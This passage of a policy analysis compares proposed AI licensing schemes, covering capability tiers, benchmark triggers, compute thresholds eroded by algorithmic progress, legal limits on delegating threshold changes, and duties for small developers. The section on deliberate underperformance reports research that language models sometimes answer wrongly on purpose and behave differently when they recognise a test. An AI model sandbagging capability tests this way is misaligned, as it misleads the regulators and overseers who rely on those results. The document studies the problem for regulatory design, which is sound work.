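In RT-4, compute overrides capability instead. Aguirre applies the tier to any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which might mean only models already in RT-3. An earlier version of the scheme, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), leaves out "also" and covers any system above either cap. Under that wording, even the harmless weather model would be illegal if it were large enough.

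Here is how four systems would fare, assuming that all of them stay below the caps.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Small chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| Leading coding agent, late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |
| Full AGI | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

A chess engine beats every human at one game and can do nothing else. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre similarly describes the Go program AlphaGo as capable but narrow and very controllable. But a chess engine also completes a task with many steps when it plays a whole game without help. Under the Future of Life Institute's earlier wording, that alone could make it strong in autonomy and move it up to RT-2. Aguirre's later version refers to real-world relevance, which seems to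 exclude board games.

A small chatbot can discuss almost anything but does few things as well as an expert. Aguirre cites a small language model as an example of a system that is general but neither autonomous nor capable, and the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI's GPT-3 in the same tier for similar reasons. Size is not part of the test, so a small model that matched experts in many fields would belong in RT-2. It would reach RT-3 if users could easily connect it to software that let it act by itself.

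Coding agents are programs that plan, write and test software. Aguirre thought in early 2025 that o3, with suitable tools, might already perform at expert level in programming, mathematics and some sciences. The leading agents of late 2026 are well beyond that and can work for hours with little supervision. They are also built on general-purpose language models, which makes them strong in all three properties, so a developer would need government approval of its safety plan before training a new one.

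Full AGI, in Aguirre's definition, could do roughly all human intellectual work by itself at or above expert level. It would be in RT-3, the same tier as the coding agent. The scheme has no higher capability threshold, so a superintelligent system would belong there too if someone managed to train and run it within the caps. Aguirre's trigger for RT-3 reads "AGI strong in autonomy, generality, and intelligence". If that covered only true AGI, a lesser system that was strong in all three properties would have no tier, though a developer might still cite the word "AGI" to object that RT-3 was never meant for coding agents.

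Another weakness of simple counting is that it gives every property the same weight. A program that designed dangerous viruses as well as the best virologists, but did nothing else and took no action by itself, would be in RT-1 with the chess engine. Its developer could train it without telling anyone, although the authorities could demand a safety case before deployment. RAAIA would treat the same program as high-concern because it has a dangerous capability. President Biden's executive order addressed this problem by setting a much lower compute threshold for reporting, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

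Some ordinary products would fall into a higher tier than Aguirre seems to want. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, and if it drives as well as an expert, it is also strong in intelligence, so its maker would have to register the system before training it. Yet *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, uses the self-driving car as an example of a system safe enough to be exempt from Aguirre's stricter liability rules.

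Intelligence is the hardest property to define. Aguirre writes that people vary too much for there to be a single human level, and that AI can be far above people at some tasks and well below them at others. A regulator would have to choose the tasks, the experts and the share of tasks on which a model must match them. Because RT-2 and RT-3 both impose duties before training, the regulator would have to make these choices by then, and the developer would have to predict its model's tier rather than measure it.

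### ControlAI's prohibitions

ControlAI's British edition would prohibit superintelligence, systems without a safety case, systems able to escape the environment they are meant to stay in, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Both editions refer to "general intelligence benchmarks" that would help determine which companies the regulator oversees, but neither names the benchmarks or specifies scores.

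ControlAI's approach is the most ambitious of the three for small models, because it would make a prohibited system illegal even if someone trained it on a single chip. RAAIA does not require tests of a model that starts below 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre's proposal places no requirements on a system that is weak in all three properties.

Violations by developers below the thresholds are hard to detect, because these developers don't need a training license and so don't file an application or submit evidence. The regulator would probably learn about a violation from an accident, a whistleblower or its own testing of published models. For small models, the list works more like criminal law than licensing, since it punishes violations without requiring a check beforehand.

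The two editions also differ on what counts as a violation. Under the British text, AI systems must not "be able to" escape their environments, so a test that revealed the ability would be enough to show a violation. In ControlAI's American edition, AI systems "must not escape", so a developer could argue that it had broken no rule until a system escaped. A prohibition meant to prevent catastrophes has to cover the ability to escape, as the British version does.

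The American edition contains a more obvious error. It bars developing or deploying AI "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, would allow only systems that nobody could show to be safe. The British edition words the rule correctly, but the rule would still be very broad if it applied to every model, because hardly anyone writes a safety case for a small chatbot. It presumably applies only to systems with what ControlAI calls capabilities of concern, which a bill would need to define.

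The chess engine would not violate any of the four prohibitions, since it surpasses people at only one task. The coding agent might violate ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI. Programmers use such agents to write and debug software for training new AI models, and the ban has no exception for work done under human direction. Read strictly, the ban would outlaw this common use of a product already on sale. A narrower rule, banning only AI that improves other AI without supervision, would affect fewer products, but a regulator would have to judge how much supervision was enough.

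### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when most new models score near the top, so it no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. This can happen quickly. Aguirre notes that GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, while o1-preview reached expert level in 2024. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, the best models scored about 90% by early 2025, and its developer had moved on to a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam.

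Reported scores on the new exam soon rose too. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported a score of 18% for OpenAI's Deep research tool, and a month later Aguirre cited claims that AI systems had scored 27% and 35%.

As ordinary models improve, more of them would pass 80% and need permits, so saturation would make RAAIA's trigger cover too many models rather than miss dangerous ones. The medium tier would gradually empty, and the agency would have to review a growing number of models far behind the frontier. If the agency instead replaced each saturated benchmark with a harder one, a model that needed a permit one year might not need one the next, although it was just as capable.

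The right response depends on whether a high score indicates danger. A high score on a general knowledge test mostly doesn't. SecurityWeek reports that such tests help people judge how useful a model is for a given task, but not whether it is capable enough to endanger humanity. Aguirre, quoted in the same article, called the FLOP count "sort of the best thing we have" for judging that danger. His later essay still uses compute for the caps but bases the lower tiers on capability.

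Tests tied to a particular harm would remain useful longer, because their scores still mean something even when every new model passes. For example, an agency could measure whether a model helps people without training in biology plan a dangerous experiment by comparing their results with those of a group that has only a search engine.

### Deliberate underperformance

RAAIA gives AI developers a reason to want low scores, at least on the official tests, because a model can keep training only if it scores below 80%. Developers normally want high scores, which attract customers.

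Under the bill, sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny is only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail plus fines. Knowingly making a false statement on a permit application is a felony, with 10 to 25 years. Mowshowitz objects that sabotage amounts to lying on an application and may be worse, so it should be a felony too. He is right that the gap creates a bad incentive, because a company that wanted to avoid the permit system would risk far less by rigging the test than by applying and lying.

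Proving the offense could be difficult, because a developer can get a low score in many ways that look innocent. It could test the model without the tools that customers will use, or give it little time to work on each question. It could also remove virology papers from the training data, but that would lower the score by making the model less dangerous, which a regulator should want. The law therefore has to distinguish between a model that lacks an ability and one whose developer has hidden it.

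Many AI companies already accept in principle that their tests should not underestimate a model's full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the companies' own safety rules, lists this intention among the features they share. RAAIA could make it a duty by requiring developers to test each model with the best tools and methods available. Aguirre uses a similar idea in his definition of autonomy, asking what someone could easily make the system do. President Biden's order also covered models that someone "could easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards for users.

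A model may also underperform without its developer's knowledge. Research in 2025 and 2026 has shown that language models can give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly, sometimes without being told to. Researchers have also found that leading models can often recognize when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. RAAIA's offense would not cover these cases because it depends on a person's intent.

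The possibility that a model holds back on capability tests affects the three drafts unequally. RAAIA is the most exposed, because a low score keeps a model in the medium tier. Under ControlAI's safety-case rule, the developer must argue convincingly that a system won't use its dangerous capabilities, and a low score is weak evidence if the model might have been holding back. Compute thresholds are unaffected, because a model cannot change how many operations its developer used to train it. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold alongside any capability test, even if capability is the better measure of danger.

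### Broad abilities from narrow training

Jules Robins, who read RAAIA after Mowshowitz asked for other reviewers, generally liked the bill but saw a "potentially huge hole" in its tiers, because a company might train a powerful model for a narrow task that turns out to require broad abilities. Robins's example was a model for predicting supply and demand. The best way to do that is to forecast events across the whole world, so a model that became good at it would have learned about far more than prices.

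Mowshowitz considered this loophole too. He doubted that a narrow purpose would earn a developer much relief under the bill, but he thought regulators should watch for the problem and that the European Union's rules were much worse in this respect. His answer is a little too relaxed, because RAAIA offers certain specialized systems a fast-track application form of less than two pages. Its examples of such systems include image generators, search engines and economic forecasting, the last of which is very close to what Robins described. Mowshowitz objected that eligibility should depend mostly on a system's underlying capabilities, not on its developer's intended use.

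The 80% trigger might not apply to some capable models. If the listed benchmarks consist of written questions, a model that takes in shipping data and outputs prices can't be tested on them, so it would never score 80%, however much it had learned about the world.

Language models are the best evidence for Robins's concern. Developers first train them on a narrow-sounding task, predicting the next fragment of text, but doing it well across a huge range of writing turned out to require some command of grammar, facts, computer code and reasoning. AlphaFold is evidence against the concern, because it predicts protein structures better than any person can and has stayed narrow.

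An important difference between AlphaFold and language models is the breadth of their training data. AlphaFold learned from proteins, while language models learned from a large part of everything people have written. President Biden's order made this distinction in its main definition, which covered only models trained on "broad data". RAAIA could use the same distinction for its fast track. A forecasting model trained on one industry's sales records would then qualify for the short form, while one trained on news, satellite images and financial data from around the world would have to go through the full process.

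The application license in ControlAI's American edition addresses a related form of evasion by requiring developers to declare the purposes and sectors for which they will use a model. According to a footnote, this would stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. The declaration works against companies that know what they have built. In Robins's example the company may not know, and only a test for abilities outside the model's stated purpose would reveal any such abilities. Aguirre's definition of generality comes closest to requiring such a test, because it depends on how a system performs on tasks nobody trained it for.

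## Who may move the thresholds, and how

Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve, so RAAIA, ControlAI's brief and Aguirre's proposal each give some body the power to change the thresholds. They differ on which body has that power and how much guidance it gets.

### How a fixed threshold decays

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, a developer who stays just under a threshold T can train a model as capable as one that needed T × k^t when the law passed. If k is 3 and the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, then after two years the developer can match a model that needed 10^24 × 3² = 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the law passed.

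The result is very sensitive to k. For a threshold of 10^24, the table lists the original compute of the models that later fall below it.

| Years since the law passed | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 |

A regulator would have to divide the threshold by k every year to cancel the drift. If it reviews the threshold once a year and then needs another year to issue a new rule, the threshold can be two years out of date. When k is 3, that makes it nine times too high.

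A fixed threshold gets stricter over time relative to the industry. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at a hundredth of the largest training run would be a 2,500th of the largest run two years later. Chips also deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, so the 10^24 run that cost roughly $560,000 in the earlier estimate would cost about $250,000 after two years. A fixed number therefore covers more and more small developers while it misses more and more capable models. People worried about the first problem want to raise the threshold, and people worried about the second want to lower it.

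Setting the threshold in dollars instead of FLOP, as RAIA does, makes the second problem worse. Each year, a fixed training budget buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, and each operation achieves more. If k is 3, the same budget therefore achieves about 4.5 times as much each year. After two years, a developer spending just under RAIA's $1 billion threshold could train a model that would have cost about $20 billion when the bill came out.

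### Estimates of k

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes k about 2.7. Their 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts k between 1.8 and 6.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still included this figure among its rates in October 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

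Some newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 when post-training (further training after the first long run) is included, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The error bars on the published estimates it collects run from about 1.1 to 300. Researchers have few data points because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend.

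The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure. It tracks models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach each level of capability. A weighted average of the resulting slopes implies that this compute requirement halves every two months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought 60× was too high but 3× too low, and pointed out that estimates based on pre-training leave out later training and distillation.

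That omission matters because the right k depends on which compute a law counts. RAAIA counts only the final training run, so a small model distilled from a large one appears to be a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Aguirre's rule also counts the teacher's compute, so that apparent gain disappears. A regulator applying RAAIA should therefore expect its threshold to decay faster than one applying Aguirre's rule.

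The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from the move to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the cap, which would help Aguirre's scheme. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of his cap. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, and credits better data.

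The price of using models is separate from k, and it has fallen faster than the older estimates of k would suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score dropped five- to tenfold a year. Some of this came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. For open models alone, with hardware gains removed, the drop was about threefold a year. Even that figure covers only the cost of running a model, which a developer can lower by spending more on training, for example by training a smaller model for longer. A regulator that mistook a tenfold yearly fall in prices for k would cut its threshold 100-fold in two years, when a ninefold cut might have been enough.

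A range of 2 to 50 is too wide for an automatic formula, so somebody has to look at recent models and decide where to set the threshold. A law could avoid the need for an agency decision by lowering its threshold by a factor of three every year, but if the true rate were 10, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years.

### What DeepSeek and run-time reasoning changed

In January 2025, within months of the release of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well. By DeepSeek's published figures, R1's base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training V3, and the training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little.

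That is a third of the threshold for ControlAI's training license, so an American company could have trained the same model without one. R1 had been public for about two months when ControlAI sent its scheme to the White House that March. Aguirre's registration rule, also set at 10^25, would not have covered it either. RAAIA's lower threshold would have covered it and required monthly tests. Mowshowitz and others thought that threshold too strict in 2024, but in this case it looks better than the ones proposed a year later.

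*Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post, concludes from R1 that fixed thresholds will always go out of date. That is an argument for revising the thresholds, and a regulator could have responded to R1 by lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24.

Reasoning at run time is harder to fix. Two users can get quite different abilities from the same weights, depending on how much compute each uses per answer, and no training threshold can distinguish between them. Aguirre's limit on running speed is the only one in the drafts that addresses this directly, but it is very loose. He estimates that o3 used up to 10^22 FLOP on a single puzzle, and a cluster running at his cap of 10^20 FLOP per second could do that much computation in 100 seconds.

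Both developments weaken the case for basing the outcome on compute alone. They matter less if compute is only a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends. The regulator can then test each model with the run-time compute a determined user could afford.

### The drafts' own remedies

RAAIA's rulemaking clause lets the administrator of its new agency change technical thresholds by regulation, and lists improvements in algorithmic efficiency as a reason to do so. A deputy administrator for standards would follow the technology and keep the rules current.

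According to Mowshowitz, the administrator would also have to review the thresholds for high concern by September 1 each year and fix any that were inadequate. As he describes it, this duty does not cover the 10^24 compute threshold for medium concern. The agency could change that number but would have no deadline for reconsidering it. This is an odd choice, because the compute threshold is the part of the bill most certain to become outdated.

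According to a summary of the rulemaking sections by Google's Gemini model, which Mowshowitz also quotes, Congress could review and disapprove the agency's rules. Congress already has this power over nearly all federal regulations under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Disapproval requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so Congress mostly uses it to cancel rules left by a previous administration. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule again without a new law. If Congress struck down a reduction in RAAIA's threshold, the agency might be unable to try again even as the threshold became more outdated.

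Under ControlAI's brief, an AI Security Board would define the thresholds and the capabilities that require a license, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group drawn from leading American universities. The brief includes no review date and no test for when a threshold should change. The board could also order companies to shut down dangerous models, so the officials who set the thresholds would help enforce them. This allows a quick response, but it leaves a developer who thinks a threshold is wrong with no independent body to persuade.

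In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre puts an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in charge of his cap. The agency and its member countries would agree on limits, which would then have legal force in each country. The agency could lower the cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, for example with a provable guarantee of safety. Lowering the cap would therefore be much easier than raising it, which fits a scheme that treats models above the cap as potentially uncontrollable.

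However, lowering the cap can work for only about a decade if k is 3, and about half as long if k is 10. With k at 3, the agency would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre's registration threshold, in a little over four years. After ten years the cap would be 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 200 days, and no inspector could watch every computer of that size.

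Aguirre also names nobody to adjust the cap between the American pause he would start with and the later agreement on international limits. American courts might resist those limits too. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as binding domestic law. Congress would probably need to pass each new limit or have an American agency adopt it.

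### Whether thresholds only tighten or never move

Mowshowitz objected that RAAIA requires a yearly review only of whether the thresholds are adequate. He wanted the test to be "adequate and necessary", so that the agency would also drop a threshold that no longer served a purpose. The rulemaking clause also emphasizes adequacy, since its stated aim is that the definitions continue to "adequately protect against major security risks". Officials could still use the general rulemaking power to relax a threshold, but nothing would require them to consider it.

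His fix would improve the bill. As the medium tier fills with models that a small company can afford to train, some will turn out to be harmless, and the agency should have to explain why those models still need monthly tests. The added word would do little to reduce safety, since a threshold that still prevented serious harm would pass.

Others fear that regulators will never tighten a threshold, and recent history supports this fear. President Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and the FRONTIER Act used it again in July 2026. If k is 3, the later threshold exempts models that would have needed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP at the time of the order. Legislators relaxed the standard by a factor of about 20 by copying a familiar number, without anyone voting to relax it.

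An older example is the export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, when the United States restricted sales of machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts, ordinary computers kept passing the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Companies have a strong reason to lobby for raising a threshold that burdens them, and the people it protects rarely notice it.

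A critic on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argued that the definitions in the Center for AI Policy's model legislation were too specific for a statute. Every model might one day exceed the compute threshold, the critic said, and later an efficient new method might leave the most dangerous models below it. Because laws are seldom repealed, the critic thought Congress should write broadly and leave the details to officials. The group's representative replied that the bill already did this, quoted the rulemaking clause, and added that today's technical assumptions might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five.

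The representative was right about the numbers, since the power to change them addresses both of the critic's examples. The clause helps less with the critic's broader complaint that the methods of governance might also go out of date. An agency can use the clause to lower 10^24 to 10^23, but it would have a harder time using it to license large amounts of run-time compute, which is a new kind of duty. Jules Robins, who reviewed the bill for Mowshowitz, saw a different weakness in the scheme's dependence on senior officials who embrace its purpose and are willing to do much more research and rulemaking.

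### The legal limits on delegation

In the United States, an agency can change a legal definition only if Congress has given it that power. Three doctrines limit how Congress can delegate that power, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* applies each of them to AI.

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its legislative power. It is currently easy to satisfy, because a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter rule, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. The Court kept the older test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telephone and internet subsidy program by six votes to three. But it expects Congress to give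 more guidance when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The paper imagines a licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that reaches the frontier with little training compute. A court could find that Congress never clearly authorized this expansion. The example seems much more plausible since the arrival of R1 and run-time reasoning.

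The last change came in 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended 40 years of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they follow the agency's view only as far as it persuades them. The paper gives the example of a dispute over "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined the term to include motors of up to three horsepower, manufacturers sued, and a court deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better reading. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, listed AI rules among the questions judges would now control. The decision does not affect definitions that Congress has expressly told an agency to write.

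Rulemaking procedure delays threshold changes further. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This takes from several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did with the waiting period for its October 2023 chip controls. Congress can also shorten the process by statute. With k at 3, a threshold drifts by a factor of about five during an 18-month rulemaking.

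### Whether RAAIA's wording would hold up

The RAAIA clause is strong under *Loper Bright* because it expressly allows the agency to modify technical thresholds and gives the reason. A court would not have to guess whether Congress meant to grant that power, so an ordinary reduction in a FLOP threshold should also survive a major-questions challenge. The aim of protecting against major security risks is at least as specific as principles the Supreme Court has accepted before, including a requirement that an agency be "generally fair and equitable".

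The cross-reference may be faulty. The clause, as the Center for AI Policy quoted it, covers thresholds in section 3(s) and lists definitions of developers, chips and hardware clusters, but Mowshowitz places the concern tiers in section 3(u). The numbering may have changed between versions. If not, the express power does not cover the 10^24 threshold. To change it, the agency would have to rely on its general rulemaking power and on the bill's use of "initially" with that figure, and a company facing new duties would have a good reason to sue. Naming the tier definitions in the clause would remove the doubt.

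Bigger changes carry more legal risk. If the agency replaced compute with some other measure, it could point out that the statute defines the tiers by dangerous capabilities, which gives it a stronger case than the agency in the paper's example. Its case would be weakest for the top tier, because the bill leaves the whole definition to the agency and supplies only a list of factors. The economic stakes are also highest there, and a Supreme Court that adopted Gorsuch's rule would probably want Congress to write that definition.

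The drafters tried to prepare for a defeat in court with a severability clause, which requires judges to amend any unconstitutional part of the act so that it still reduces risk as far as the Constitution allows. The policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt read the clause as a claim that AI is too frightening for constitutional limits. Mowshowitz thought it looked bad at first but made sense on a closer reading. The clause is milder than Mittelsteadt suggested, but it probably wouldn't work, because courts are reluctant to rewrite statutes. If a court struck down the power to revise thresholds, the 10^24 threshold would most likely stay in force and become outdated.

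The other drafts would need more work before the same tests could be applied to them. ControlAI's brief gives its board no principle to follow, so a bill based on it would have to add one. Aguirre suggests that an executive order or an existing agency could impose registration within a year. That approach would be the most exposed to a major-questions challenge because it would not rest on a new statute.

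### Revision powers in actual laws and bills

Legislators have been more cautious than the advocates about letting officials move the thresholds. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds from January 2027, but only a statute could have changed the $100 million cost test. SB 53 gives officials less power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them.

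New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, includes its threshold in a definition quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Only the legislature can change a number in a statutory definition, unless the statute expressly lets an agency do so.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would let an under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The under secretary would have to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account.

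These instructions conflict, because more efficient algorithms make models below 10^26 more dangerous, but the official could not respond by lowering the threshold. RAAIA cites the same trend as a reason to tighten. The House bill would be easy to defend in court, since its authorization is explicit and its criteria are detailed, but it solves only the problem of covering too many companies. Letting the official "adjust" the thresholds instead of "increase" them would fix this without any other change to the criteria.

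Two other federal proposals would have officials advise Congress. Under the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Cato Institute, the Commerce Department's AI center would suggest updates to the definitions, and the provisions on the center would expire after three years. A summary from the Office of Senator Blackburn describes a framework in which the White House science office would recommend updates each year. This approach avoids nearly every delegation problem, but each change needs a new act of Congress. With k at 3, two years of debate would leave a threshold out of date by a factor of nine.

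The European Commission has broader power to move thresholds than any other existing body. It can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

| Law or proposal | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | New federal agency | Either, though the review asks only about adequacy | Yearly for high concern |
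| ControlAI's brief | AI Security Board | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Keep the Future Human* | International agency and its members | Either, but raising needs strong proof of safety | Not specified |
| SB 53 | State legislature, on official advice | Either | Yearly from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department official | Up only | Every two years |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Congress, on official advice | Either | Not specified |
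| Blackburn framework | Congress, on official advice | Either | Yearly |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | As technology changes |

The Trump administration has tried a definition without a number. The Center for American Progress reports that a voluntary federal framework, which officials reportedly finished in August 2026 but did not publish, is best understood as covering general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today's" refers to August 2026, the framework will cover more models every year, no matter how little they cost to train. If the reference date moves forward over time, models will drop out when better ones appear, as they do under the frontier half of RAAIA's high-concern definition.

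## Duties and exemptions below the permit line

Most AI developers would never need RAAIA's permits for high-concern models or RAIA's deployment permit. Their duties would depend on the model in some drafts and on the company's budget in others. Several drafts include shortcuts for small companies, researchers and makers of specialized tools.

### RAAIA's medium-concern tier

A developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP or more would file a training plan before starting. According to Mowshowitz, the plan states who is training the model and where, including any cloud service, and the most compute the developer will use. It also gives the model's purpose and its final scores on benchmarks that the agency selects. He says the developer doesn't wait for approval after filing, but tests the model every month and must stop if a score reaches 80%.

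The compute limit and the location are the easiest items to verify, because officials could compare them with a cloud provider's records. If a developer registered a limit of 2 × 10^24 FLOP and then rented enough chips for ten times as much, the agency would have reason to ask for an explanation.

Mowshowitz found it odd to define a "purpose" for an AI, and also odd to ask for final scores before training. His doubt about purpose makes sense for a general chatbot, which is meant to do whatever its users ask. A stated purpose is more useful for a specialized system. For example, officials could ask why a company had trained a fraud detector on chemistry papers.

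Monthly tests would not burden a small company much. On 100 H100 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes nearly four months, with three tests along the way. Faster runs can finish between tests, so the agency would learn more if every developer also had to test the finished model.

### Aguirre's tiers below full AGI

Aguirre promises "proportionate oversight" for systems that are weaker or more specialized than AGI. Under the tiers in his appendix, developers of RT-0 systems have no duties. RT-1 developers can train freely, but the authorities may require a safety case before release, depending on the system's risk and intended use. RT-2 developers must register the system with their national government before training. Before deployment, they also need independent safety audits and a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level, and the authorities must approve both.

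RT-2 therefore contains something close to a deployment permit. RAAIA's medium tier has nothing as demanding, since a developer can release a medium-concern model without approval. The difference is largest for specialized products. An expert-level self-driving car falls in RT-2, so its maker would have to prepare a full safety case. Under RAAIA, if the car needed a permit at all, the maker could apply with a form of less than two pages.

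Aguirre's proposal has no separate exemption for universities or small companies. Any developer, whatever its size or wealth, can avoid duties by building a system that lacks at least two of the three properties.

### Fast tracks, fees and existing systems

RAAIA's short form is for specialized systems. Mowshowitz lists the bill's examples as self-driving cars, navigation systems, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. He thought the list started well and got worse. He was sure that an image generator could do frightening things, even from a prompt of "typically no more than thirty words of text".

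Mowshowitz also suggested a more sympathetic reading, that the list is mostly for small fine-tuning jobs. If a shop adapts an existing language model to recommend shoes, the regulator has little reason to review the whole model again. He wanted an easy waiver for anyone who could show that their work "cannot create any new dangers". This is a better test than a list of uses because it depends on what the developer has added to the model.

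ControlAI's proposal would require an application license for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, even a one-person company making a booking assistant for dentists. The AI regulator would automatically approve an application that was substantially similar to an existing license and had "no significant capability upgrades". Otherwise it would have to review every small change to every app, and it probably couldn't keep up. The product might still need approval from the regulator for its own sector, such as health.

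The comparison with existing licenses is the weak point. If a developer improves its product by 5% in each of ten updates, no single update looks significant, but the product ends up 63% better (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it fully reviewed. The rule should also state whether a newcomer can rely on a competitor's license. If it can't, established companies would get automatic approvals while new ones went through the full process for nearly identical products.

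RAAIA would charge application fees but exempt research, open-source and fast-track applicants. It also includes "support for small business", though Mowshowitz notes that the bill gives no amounts. He thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. ControlAI suggests funding its regulator through charges on the companies it oversees, as the Food and Drug Administration does, so that regulator might depend more on fees. The brief has no waiver for small companies or universities, so a university with 200 H100s would need the compute license, and would have to track its hardware and verify its users' identities.

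For a startup, waiting is likely to cost more than the fee. RAAIA gives reviewers 60 days to evaluate an application. If a company has reserved 1,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, it pays $48,000 a day, or about $2.9 million over 60 days, whether or not it can use them. A short form saves some staff time but doesn't guarantee the fast decision the company also needs.

RAAIA's shortcuts are part of the permit process, which only high-concern systems enter, and Mowshowitz's review mentions no similar relief from medium-concern duties. A university that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would still have to register a plan and test the model every month, possibly on written questions that a weather model can't answer. The drafters could fix this by letting specialized systems skip irrelevant tests.

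RAAIA also exempts existing systems from its permit rules. The exemption means companies don't have to withdraw products when the law takes effect, but it favors whoever released a powerful model first. A newcomer that trained an equally capable model a year later might need four permits. The advantage would fade as companies replaced their models, since the bill requires new permits for each new model and substantial change.

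### RAIA's billion-dollar line

RAIA replaced most of this with a simpler rule that exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow AI "with limited applications".

The Center for AI Policy's announcement gave balance as the reason. Green-Lowe said the bill would let innovation flourish and put "a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems". He expected that within a few years the largest models would become smarter and more powerful than the people controlling them, which explains why the group concentrated on large models. The announcement doesn't explain why the line is $1 billion instead of, say, $100 million.

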